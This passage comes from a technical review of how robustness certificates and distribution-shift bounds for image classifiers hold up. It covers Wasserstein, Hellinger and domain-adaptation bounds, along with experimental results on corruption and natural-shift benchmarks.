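Even for inputs alone, the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples. It takes around 100 points to put every location in a unit square within about 0.1 of a point, around 1,000 in a cube, and around $10^d$ in $d$ dimensions. A sample of $n$ inputs therefore leaves gaps of roughly $n^{-1/d}$, and the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is about that large. Halving this error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about a million times as many for $d=20$. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, but probably in more than 20.

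Estimating the distance between two distributions from samples gives a value that is too high on average. Random noise is an extreme case. If all 3,072 values of a small colour picture are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two such pictures are typically about 22.6 apart in Euclidean distance. Two samples of a million pictures each from this distribution would give an estimate above 20, although the true distance is zero. Using such an estimate in the bound therefore usually makes the bound useless rather than false.

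*TRACE* (2026) replaces the unobservable quantities with ones a developer can compute. For the distance, it uses the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the transport cost that is fast to compute, on the model's internal features. This requires a limit on how much the feature map can stretch or shrink distances. For the Lipschitz constant, it uses a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the gradient norms at held-out examples. The result may be a good diagnostic, but it is no longer a guarantee, because a shift can move inputs to places as steep as the 1% of examples that the 99th percentile leaves out.

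Before deployment, there are no deployment inputs to sample, so the distance between the two distributions is a design assumption, such as "the inputs will move by at most 0.1 on average". The proof covers only deployments that satisfy this assumption. After deployment, an operator can measure the shift so far, but not future shifts.

Some systems avoid the problem because they choose their own inputs. In the personalised-medicine setting, an optimiser searches for treatments that a predictive model scores highly. It can control how far its proposals are from the training data by restricting the search to nearby ones.

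*When Environments Shift* (2026), on robot planning, instead uses a generative model to predict the data in a new environment. If the generated data are within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the real data, the distribution of the planner's prediction-error scores is off by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the factors that scale the scores. The planner can widen its safety margins to account for this error. The guarantee depends on a proven bound on the generative model's error in an environment for which the model may have little data.

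### Distances that don't fit the shift

Suppose a change in camera exposure raises every value in every 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture has 150,528 values, so it moves a Euclidean distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. The Wasserstein distance between the original and brightened distributions is therefore also about 39. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 that never exceeds 1, the bound allows the risk to rise by 39, which is more than the risk could rise anyway. The bound stops being useful once the pictures brighten by about two thirds of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale.

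A much smaller change can alter the correct label. Lowering each value by 0.2 in a 5 by 5 pixel spot of a medical scan moves it a distance of only 1.7, but may turn a healthy scan into a diseased one. No choice of Lipschitz constant fixes this, because the brightened picture is 22 times as far from its original and needs to keep the same label.

The shift is only 0.1 in the l-infinity norm. But a loss with a constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm may have a constant as high as 388 in the l-infinity norm, which gives the same bound of 39.

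### Training against the worst nearby distribution

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train a model to have a low loss on every distribution near the training distribution. They measure nearness by the average squared distance that examples move, written $\rho$. Each example keeps its label as it moves.

Searching over all nearby distributions is impractical, so they charge a price $\gamma$ for movement. For each training example $z_0$, the program looks for the altered example $z$ that maximises the loss minus the price:

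$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\max_z\,\{\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\}.$$

It then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that altered example. For every $\rho$ and $\gamma$, with high probability, the risk on any distribution within $\rho$ is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\text{average of }\phi_\gamma\text{ over the training set}+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ accounts for the limited number of examples.

If the loss rises with slope $b$ around every example, the best move has length $b/(2\gamma)$ and raises $\phi_\gamma$ above the ordinary loss by $b^2/(4\gamma)$. Choosing the best $\gamma$ gives a total increase of $b\sqrt\rho$, which is 0.1 when $b=0.5$ and $\rho=0.04$. Like the Lipschitz bound, this is slope times distance, but $b$ is the slope near the data. Steep regions far from any example matter less because moving there incurs a larger penalty.

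The certificate is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. The search is guaranteed to do so when the penalty on shifting the data is large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, which requires smooth activations. A large penalty also limits the guarantee to small shifts. On MNIST, with smooth activations, the condition held for 98% of the training examples. All the methods tested reached at least 99% test accuracy. Sinha and colleagues' method was the most resistant to small attacks but did worse than others against large ones. Sinha and colleagues leave $\epsilon_n$ out of their plots of the certificate and acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use.

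*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee for ordinary training that compares the solution chosen on the old distribution with the best possible solution for a new distribution at most a stated distance away. The proof moves from the new distribution to the old one and back, so the shift enters the bound twice. The proof also relies heavily on the assumption that the set of possible solutions is finite. The paper leaves a similar bound for mixed-integer problems open.

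### Certified accuracy when labels move with the examples

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) also lets examples move only if they keep their labels. This removes the need for smooth labels, because a pedestrian photographed in worse light is still a pedestrian. In the example where labels flip at zero, the distance between the training and deployment distributions becomes infinite, since no training example has the deployment label. The distance also becomes infinite if the class frequencies change at all, even by one extra pedestrian per thousand images, because some label would then have to change.

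Their method adds one random change to each input before classifying it. If two inputs are close, their randomly changed versions overlap so much that the chances of a correct answer must be similar. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shift of average size $\varepsilon$, accuracy falls by at most

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. For small shifts this is about $0.4\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. The result holds for any underlying classifier, and each prediction needs only one run of it. It limits the overall accuracy and says nothing about any single prediction.

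For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues add the noise to three numbers instead of to the pixel values. These numbers count how many times the red, green and blue intensities double. With $\sigma=0.8$ and an average shift of 0.2 in the space of these numbers, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If the exposure change above were measured in pixel distance, the same guarantee would need a $\sigma$ of about 155, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

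On CIFAR-10, one variant keeps a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. It picks one colour channel at random and discards the other two. Normalising the channel's maximum to 1 cancels any scaling, so the shift does not change what the classifier receives. Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

The drawback is a narrow definition of the shift. If a deployment picture is not an exact recolouring of a picture from the original distribution, its distance is infinite. Dusk does not fit this definition because it adds shadows and headlights as well as changing the colours. Kumar and colleagues leave weather and similar shifts to future work.

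Their proof does not directly apply to rotation, because it requires that two changes in a row equal one combined change. Rotating a pixel image by 5 degrees twice does not give exactly the same image as rotating it by 10, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. A verifier can instead check a test image for every angle in a range. If 80% of test images are classified correctly at all angles up to 10 degrees, then accuracy is at least 80% however the angles are distributed within that range, apart from sampling error. This again assumes that nothing else about the images changes.

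### Bounds for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do without any assumption about the model. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which compares the probability densities $p$ and $q$ of the two distributions:

$$H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a classifier with error rate $e$ on the old distribution and a shift of at most $H$, the new error rate is at most

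$$e+2(1-H^2)\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)\,e(1-e)}+H^2(2-H^2)(1-2e),$$

as long as $H^2\le1-\sqrt e$. An error rate of 5% can rise to 13% for $H=0.1$, to 37% for $H=0.3$ and to 66% for $H=0.5$.

The formula uses only an error rate and a distance, so the computation required hardly depends on the size of the model. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and to language classifiers. Their guarantees hold with 99% probability over the sampled test data.

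The bound can equal the actual error rate. In one experiment, training digits from 0 to 4 are green and those from 5 to 9 are red, so the classifier learns to rely on colour. It fails on the test data, where the colours are swapped. If 10% of the deployment images have swapped colours, $H$ is 0.23. For a classifier with no errors on the old data, the formula then gives a new error rate of at most 10%, which is the actual rate if the classifier gets every swapped image wrong.

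For other shifts the bound is far too pessimistic, because it covers every shift of the same size. In the earlier infection example, the share of infected patients falls from 20% to 2%. If this is a pure label shift, $H$ is again 0.23, and for an error rate that starts at 5%, the formula gives a limit of 27%. The true limit is 6.1%, reached when all the errors are among uninfected patients. An engineer who knows the error rate for each class can compute the new rate directly.

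The Hellinger distance also ignores how far apart inputs are. If every winter reading is 6.5 degrees and every summer reading is 6.6, the two distributions don't overlap, so $H=1$ and the bound guarantees nothing. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues consider such measures unsuitable for new kinds of input. Weber and colleagues found their bound much tighter than two Wasserstein certificates, but they compared them on a mixture of Gaussians, which always overlaps with its shifted version. They also describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

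### The domain-adaptation bound

The methods so far start from one trained model. Research on domain adaptation asks whether a learner can do well on a new distribution when it has labelled data from the old one and only unlabelled inputs from the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a family $\mathcal H$ of two-class classifiers and two quantities. The first is the greatest change in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree:

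$$D=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_P[h\ne h']-\Pr\nolimits_Q[h\ne h']\big|.$$

The other, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on both distributions that a single classifier in the family can achieve. For every $h$ in the family,

$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_P(h)+D+\lambda.$$

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$:

1. On the new distribution, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[h\ne h^*]$.
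2. By the definition of $D$, they disagree at most $D$ more often on the new distribution than on the old one.
3. On the old distribution, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h\ne h^*]\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives the bound, since $R_P(h^*)+R_Q(h^*)=\lambda$.

A different term of the bound is large in each counterexample. When labels flip at zero, a threshold at zero classifies both distributions correctly, so $\lambda=0$. But thresholds at −0.001 and 0 disagree on every training input and on no deployment input, so $D=1$. With the interleaved points, no two thresholds disagree much more often on one distribution than on the other, so $D$ is only 0.002. But $\lambda$ is 0.998, because any threshold that is right about most of one set is wrong about most of the other.

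$D$ can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The estimate is too low if training doesn't find the best such classifier, which is usually intractable to find. The statistical error also grows with the flexibility of the family, as in EASA's example of a generalisation bound. For thresholds, this error falls to about 0.02 with a million inputs from each distribution, but a family as flexible as a typical neural network needs far more.

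Unlabelled data cannot give an estimate of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels in deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that adaptation is hopeless when $\lambda$ is large. A popular method that trains a network's internal features to look the same on both distributions can make $\lambda$ large. For example, a feature that discards the thermometer reading makes winter and summer identical, so $D=0$, but any rule based on it is wrong in one of the two seasons, so $\lambda=1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that matching the input distributions cannot supply labels for regions where the old data had none.

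Replacing $D$ with the Wasserstein distance doesn't remove the problem. The bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) still contains $\lambda$. For classifiers with Lipschitz constant $K$, the bound in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) contains $2K$ times the distance, plus terms that depend on the labels.

### What no learner can do without deployment labels

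*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that no algorithm can avoid the unobservable term in general. Even under covariate shift, neither a small $D$ nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own. In both cases there are distributions such that, for any learner and any number of examples, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

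For a small $D$, the proof uses the interleaved points. One candidate rule labels all the even points 1 and another labels them all 0, while both agree with the training data on the odd points. The learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled data under either rule, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier gets each deployment input right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

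If $D$ and $\lambda$ are both small, plain training on the old data succeeds, and the assumption of covariate shift adds nothing. Engineers often rely on that assumption to reweight the training data to resemble the deployment inputs. The paper gives two tasks that differ only in the labels of the deployment inputs. In one, reweighting lowers the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero, and in the other it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

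These theorems allow the worst possible labelling rule. Real labels are usually more regular, which helps, but only to a limited extent. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, including a small family that contains a perfect classifier for the new task. They also identify settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are often much cheaper.

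The results don't apply once the learner has some labels from deployment, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can then be drastically different. With 300 independently drawn and correctly labelled deployment examples, an operator can estimate a model's error rate in deployment to within 8 percentage points, with 95% probability. This requires no Lipschitz constant, no distance between distributions and no assumption about how labels vary. The estimate applies to the distribution at the time of sampling, so the operator needs new labels if conditions change again.

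## Experiments on stability under real distribution shifts

The bounds for shifted distributions depend on assumptions about labels and distances that operators can rarely check. Researchers have therefore taken models trained to be stable under small input changes and measured how well they perform when conditions change. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and nearly all tested image classifiers that newer models have overtaken, so the percentages they report are historical.

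Lowering a picture's contrast, like brightening it, can move it far outside its certified radius. For a CIFAR-10 picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, halving the contrast is a Euclidean change of 6.9, or 49 times the common test radius of 36/255. Experiments on such pictures test whether training for stability also helps far outside the certified radius.

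### Natural shifts in photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing test images, and natural if it consists of unaltered photographs from another source. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

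Models with higher accuracy on the usual test set tend to do better on shifted ones too, so high accuracy after a shift is not by itself a sign of stability. Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on each shifted set from accuracy on the usual one. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds this prediction. Relative robustness applies to models trained with a method meant to improve robustness, and is the gain in accuracy on the shifted set over the same model trained without that method. A useful training method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

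Suppose ordinary models with 70% accuracy on the usual test set get 58% on a new one, and those with 76% get 64%. Adversarial training lowers one model's usual accuracy from 76% to 70%, and the model then gets 61% on the new test set. Its effective robustness is +3 points, but its relative robustness is −3 points. It loses less accuracy under the shift than other models with 70% usual accuracy, but an operator would still do better with the original model.

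Taori and colleagues tested models on video clips. For each clip, they took one frame and its neighbours, which look nearly the same to a person, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. For the ResNet-50 models, however, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Neighbouring frames are the natural shift that most resembles a small input change, and even there the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

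On ImageNetV2, resistance to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.05). Training on much more data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. On ImageNetV2, the best model trained this way reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, is an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of +5.7, so it did better than its ordinary counterpart. A plausible reason is that a painting keeps an object's shape but changes its fine texture, and adversarially trained models rely less on fine detail.

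Lipschitz-constrained networks also start with lower accuracy. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, Chiron and colleagues measured 93.0% accuracy for an unconstrained ResNet-18. A constrained version with 63.1% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 reached only 76.9%, and one with a looser constraint reached 86.6% but had only 34.5% certified accuracy. If each point of ordinary accuracy adds about one point of accuracy after the shift, the first constrained network needs about 16 points of effective robustness to match the unconstrained one, and the second about 6.

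### Noise, fog and image frequencies

Corruption benchmarks alter test images with computer-generated noise, blur, weather or contrast changes. The best known are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which each contain 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improve accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but reduce it under fog and low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) cites a CIFAR-10 example in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.7% to 55.3%.

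They explain the difference in terms of the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, while random noise has equal energy at all of them, so noise mainly drowns out fine detail. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore that detail and rely on gradual changes, which fog and low contrast alter.

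Yin and colleagues added noise with a fixed Euclidean length of 8 to CIFAR-10 images. With noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the models trained adversarially or with noise. With noise only at high frequencies, those two models did far better than the ordinary one. Yin and colleagues also filtered out fine detail before passing images to a model, which improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast, much as adversarial training does.

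The frequency explanation doesn't predict every case. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The model became more stable under low-frequency changes but less accurate in fog. Matching the frequencies of a corruption is therefore not enough to prepare a model for it.

AutoAugment trains a model on images altered by many different transformations, which its developers selected to improve ordinary accuracy. It gives no stability guarantee, but in Yin and colleagues' tests it averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for noise training and 81% for adversarial training.

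Results for handwritten digits conflict. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) found that three adversarially trained models were significantly less accurate on corrupted digits than an ordinary model. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks trained to be easy to certify against l-infinity changes on the same benchmark. It reports that this training improved on ordinary training except under brightness changes, but it also describes large gains or large losses depending on the corruption. A network's rank in certified accuracy had little to do with its rank on corrupted digits.

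The *CTBENCH* score is accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by ordinary accuracy, which can favour weak models. A model that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, higher than the 0.83 for a model that falls from 90% to 75%. This can't explain the conflicting results on digits, where ordinary accuracy is nearly equal, at 99.5% for standard training and 99.2% for one of the certified networks. Those results may conflict because the two studies tested different models. The choice of score matters much more on CIFAR-10, where the best certified network for changes up to 8/255 classifies only 54% of ordinary pictures correctly.

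### Adversarial robustness after a shift

Someone may also attack a system after conditions have changed. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models trained to resist attacks. They attacked the original test pictures, versions with the 15 standard corruptions, and four natural variants of each data set. They measured the share of pictures still classified correctly under attack, which is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

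After a distribution shift, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points across CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, 20 points across those trained against l2 attacks, and 27 points across ImageNet models. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, it fell by 30 points in fog and 32 under low contrast, but only 9 under Gaussian noise. Ordinary accuracy also fell more in fog than under Gaussian noise.

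The following table shows three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images. The shifted figures weight natural shifts and corruptions equally.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Attacked accuracy, original | Attacked accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
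| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck has the highest accuracy after a shift and almost no resistance to attacks. A model can therefore perform well after a shift and still be extremely sensitive to small, deliberate changes.

Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models lose the most under a shift and that progress brings diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points, since BDM, the more robust model, loses 26 points of attacked accuracy and FBF loses 18. But BDM loses slightly less in proportion, keeping 63% of its attacked accuracy while FBF keeps 58%.

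For most shifts, a model's accuracy under attack before the shift linearly predicts its accuracy under attack after it. Li and colleagues extended these linear fits to a hypothetical model that no attack can fool on the original images. Its predicted accuracy under attack after a shift is 66% and 71% for the two CIFAR-10 groups and 43% for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in accuracy under attack before the shift corresponds to an increase of only about one point after it.

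These ceilings depend on the trend continuing. The best l-infinity model on CIFAR-10 has an attacked accuracy of 71% on the original pictures, so the line extends 29 points beyond that model. The line also fits poorly for some shifts, including noise, fog and contrast, where mostly the better models depart from it. One of them, HAT, lost 46 points of attacked accuracy under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss.

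Li and colleagues also tested the models on the original pictures with six kinds of attack that were not used in training. Accuracy under these attacks was 18, 42 and 22 points lower for the three groups than under the familiar attack. For CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, resistance to the familiar attack was almost unrelated to resistance to an attack that slightly warps the picture.

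### Certified models on corrupted pictures

A smoothed classifier can compute a new certificate for every picture, including corrupted ones. The certificate is as valid in fog as in clear weather, but its radius may be much smaller. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$, if fog lowers the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 90% to 70%, the prediction stays the same but the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.26.

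Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius before and after corruption, counting the radius as zero for every wrong prediction. They sorted the corruptions by whether they mainly affect high, middle or low frequencies. These are their results for models trained with Gaussian noise:

| Data set | Original pictures | All corruptions | High | Middle | Low |
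|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

The average radius falls by 21% on CIFAR-10 and by 57% on ImageNet. It falls most for low-frequency corruptions such as fog, frost and low contrast, which reduce the ImageNet model's average radius by 74%. Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that these pictures are not simply too hard, because other robust models without certificates keep a high accuracy on them. The average radius alone doesn't show whether the decline comes from more wrong predictions or from smaller radii around the correct ones.

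Better training recovers part of the loss. FourierMix, a method from Sun, Mehra and colleagues, varies the strength and position of every frequency in the training pictures. They combine it with a penalty on predictions that differ between altered versions of the same picture. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, this raises the average radius from 0.256 to 0.397. A simpler consistency penalty without FourierMix reaches 0.395, so nearly all of the ImageNet improvement seems to come from consistency. On CIFAR-10-C, the simpler penalty raises the radius from 0.363 to 0.439, and the full method to 0.460. The average radius on low-frequency ImageNet corruptions is still only 0.239 with the full method, compared with 0.750 on the original pictures.

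These radii are lower bounds, so the true distances may have shrunk less than the radii did, but an operator relying on the certificate can count only on the guaranteed distance.

### Several training domains and transfer to new tasks

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models on images from several domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. Both certified robustness and robustness measured by attacks carried over to the new domain. In a medical application, training on adversarially altered images made robustness carry over much better, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. This experiment comes closest to field use of all those described here.

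The conflict with the corruption results may come from the training data. Li and colleagues trained their models on a single domain, so the models couldn't learn which features change between domains. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) attributes the loss of certified robustness in new domains to spurious correlations and proposes training models to identify the causes of the label instead. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them can have a large certified radius on every pasture photograph and still fail on cows photographed on a beach.

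Alhamoud and colleagues also found that visual similarity between the training and test domains poorly predicted how well robustness carried over. They measured similarity with FID, which is based on a Wasserstein distance between simplified descriptions of the two sets of images. This finding is consistent with the inequality that limits risk by such a distance, because an upper limit can hold without predicting the actual loss. But ranking new sites by their FID from the training data would not reliably show where a robust model will fail.

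Smoothing can also target the expected shift. *GSmooth* (2022) applies random image transformations instead of only pixel noise, and it improved accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested. The tests covered only corruptions without a random component, such as certain blurs. The approach suits an operator who knows which transformations to expect, and gains on those transformations are not evidence of gains on others.

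Robust models can also be better starting points for new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that adversarially trained models were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet but often more accurate after further training on another classification task. The robust models' internal features seem to be more widely useful. However, the further training requires labelled examples from the new task, which an operator doesn't have when conditions change without warning.

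### Confounded comparisons and chosen benchmarks

Most of these studies compare models that differ in more than their stability. BDM and FBF, for example, also differ in architecture and training data. Li and colleagues found that extra data and newer architectures both raise attacked accuracy after a shift, so BDM's lead can't be attributed to stability training alone. Relative robustness is a fairer comparison because it compares a model with a version of the same model without the intervention. But the intervention usually also changes ordinary accuracy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of stability.

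The choice of test pictures can also determine the result. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training that lowered a model's ImageNet accuracy below that of the ResNet-50 would therefore appear very harmful on ImageNet-A, even if it had no other effect on how the model handles unusual photographs.

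An average over corruptions depends on which ones the benchmark includes. CIFAR-10-C has five corruptions in each of Sun, Mehra and colleagues' three frequency groups. A training method that gains 10 points on each of the high and middle groups and loses 10 on the low group improves the average by 3.3 points. The same method could still lose 10 points on images from a harbour camera that often operates in fog, which belongs to the low group. In Sun, Mehra and colleagues' experiments, adding AutoAugment to noise training slightly raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C, from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of corruptions. They suspect that AutoAugment's transformations overlap too much with those in CIFAR-10-C.

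*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one severity can disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger, and that this also happens with large pretrained models. Two models with the same score at the tested severities can therefore perform very differently at severities between or beyond those tested. An operator who expects fog needs results for several densities, including some thicker than any recorded.

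Such tests are best done with labelled pictures from the new conditions, but Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs no new labels. They measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked pictures, before and after a shift. The two rates were close to linearly related, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for a natural variant of CIFAR-10 and 0.95 for impulse noise. Earlier work used similar lines to estimate ordinary accuracy after a shift. If accuracy under attack follows the same line as agreement, an operator can fit the line on unlabelled pictures and use it to estimate a model's accuracy under attack after the shift. The estimate could be far off for a model like HAT, which departs from the trend.

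## Stable but wrong predictions, and certificates that fail in running code

A certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same around an input, not that the prediction is right. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No change to an input can alter the classifier's prediction, so every certified radius is infinite. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10% at any radius.

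An operator can see whether a new prediction is certified, but not whether it is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested networks trained for large certified radii and counted the certified predictions and how many of them were correct. The last column below follows from these counts.

| Data set | Radius | Wrong, all predictions | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong, certified predictions |
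|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.6% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 10.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 28.1% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-10, certified predictions are wrong about half as often as predictions in general, so a certificate is some evidence that the answer is right, but on HIGGS it is hardly any. These rates apply only to test data from the training distribution. To certify correctness, a program would need the true answer while the model is running, and Brau and colleagues say that no current approach comes close to this.

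### The largest radii can be far from the data

A classifier with one input $x$ and the score $f(x)=x$ predicts one class for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its certified radius is $|x|$, the exact distance to the boundary. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, none has a radius above 1, but an input of 1,000 has a radius of 1,000.

The cold-store model behaves the same way. If a broken thermometer reads −200 degrees, the model returns "safe" with a certified radius of 208 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for a genuine reading of 5. The certificate is valid, but the reading contains no information about the goods.

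High confidence doesn't show that an input resembles the training data either. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2019), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved, under a mild condition on the weights, that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as desired. Far enough out, the network is linear along the ray from zero through the input, so the gaps between its class scores keep growing.

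Some methods can guarantee low confidence on certain unfamiliar inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2020) combines the classifier with two simple models of how likely an input is. One fits the training data closely and the other is much broader. When the broad model gives an input a far higher likelihood, the system returns nearly equal probabilities for all classes. At −200 degrees, it would give "safe" and "too warm" about 50% each. Because both likelihoods have simple formulas, Meinke and Hein can prove an upper limit on the confidence throughout a region around a distant input.

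Unfamiliar pictures can also lie close to the training data in pixel distance. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train a network so that a verifier can prove the network's confidence is low throughout a small l-infinity region around such a picture. Béthune and colleagues (2023) instead train a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to estimate the distance to the edge of the region the training data occupy. If the network estimates that an input is 0.5 outside the edge, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the estimate to inside.

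These guarantees have the same limitation as certificates for predicted classes. They prove that an input flagged as unfamiliar stays flagged after small changes, but they do not prove that the detector flags every unfamiliar input.

### When the correct answer changes but the prediction does not

A stable prediction can also be wrong because the correct answer changes inside the certified region. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, first showed how much of a picture an ordinary classifier can ignore. They built a photograph classifier that can run backwards. Besides the 1,000 class scores, it produces many other numbers that play no part in the prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph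 but had exactly the scores of the first. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for a standard 152-layer residual network.

Those changes were large, and the networks had no certificates. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argue that training for stability can cause the same problem with small changes. One example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier is very stable. But the same step can make an image that a person reads as a 1 identical to an image that a person reads as a 4.

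*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST with human labellers. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then made the test digit look more like that image, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

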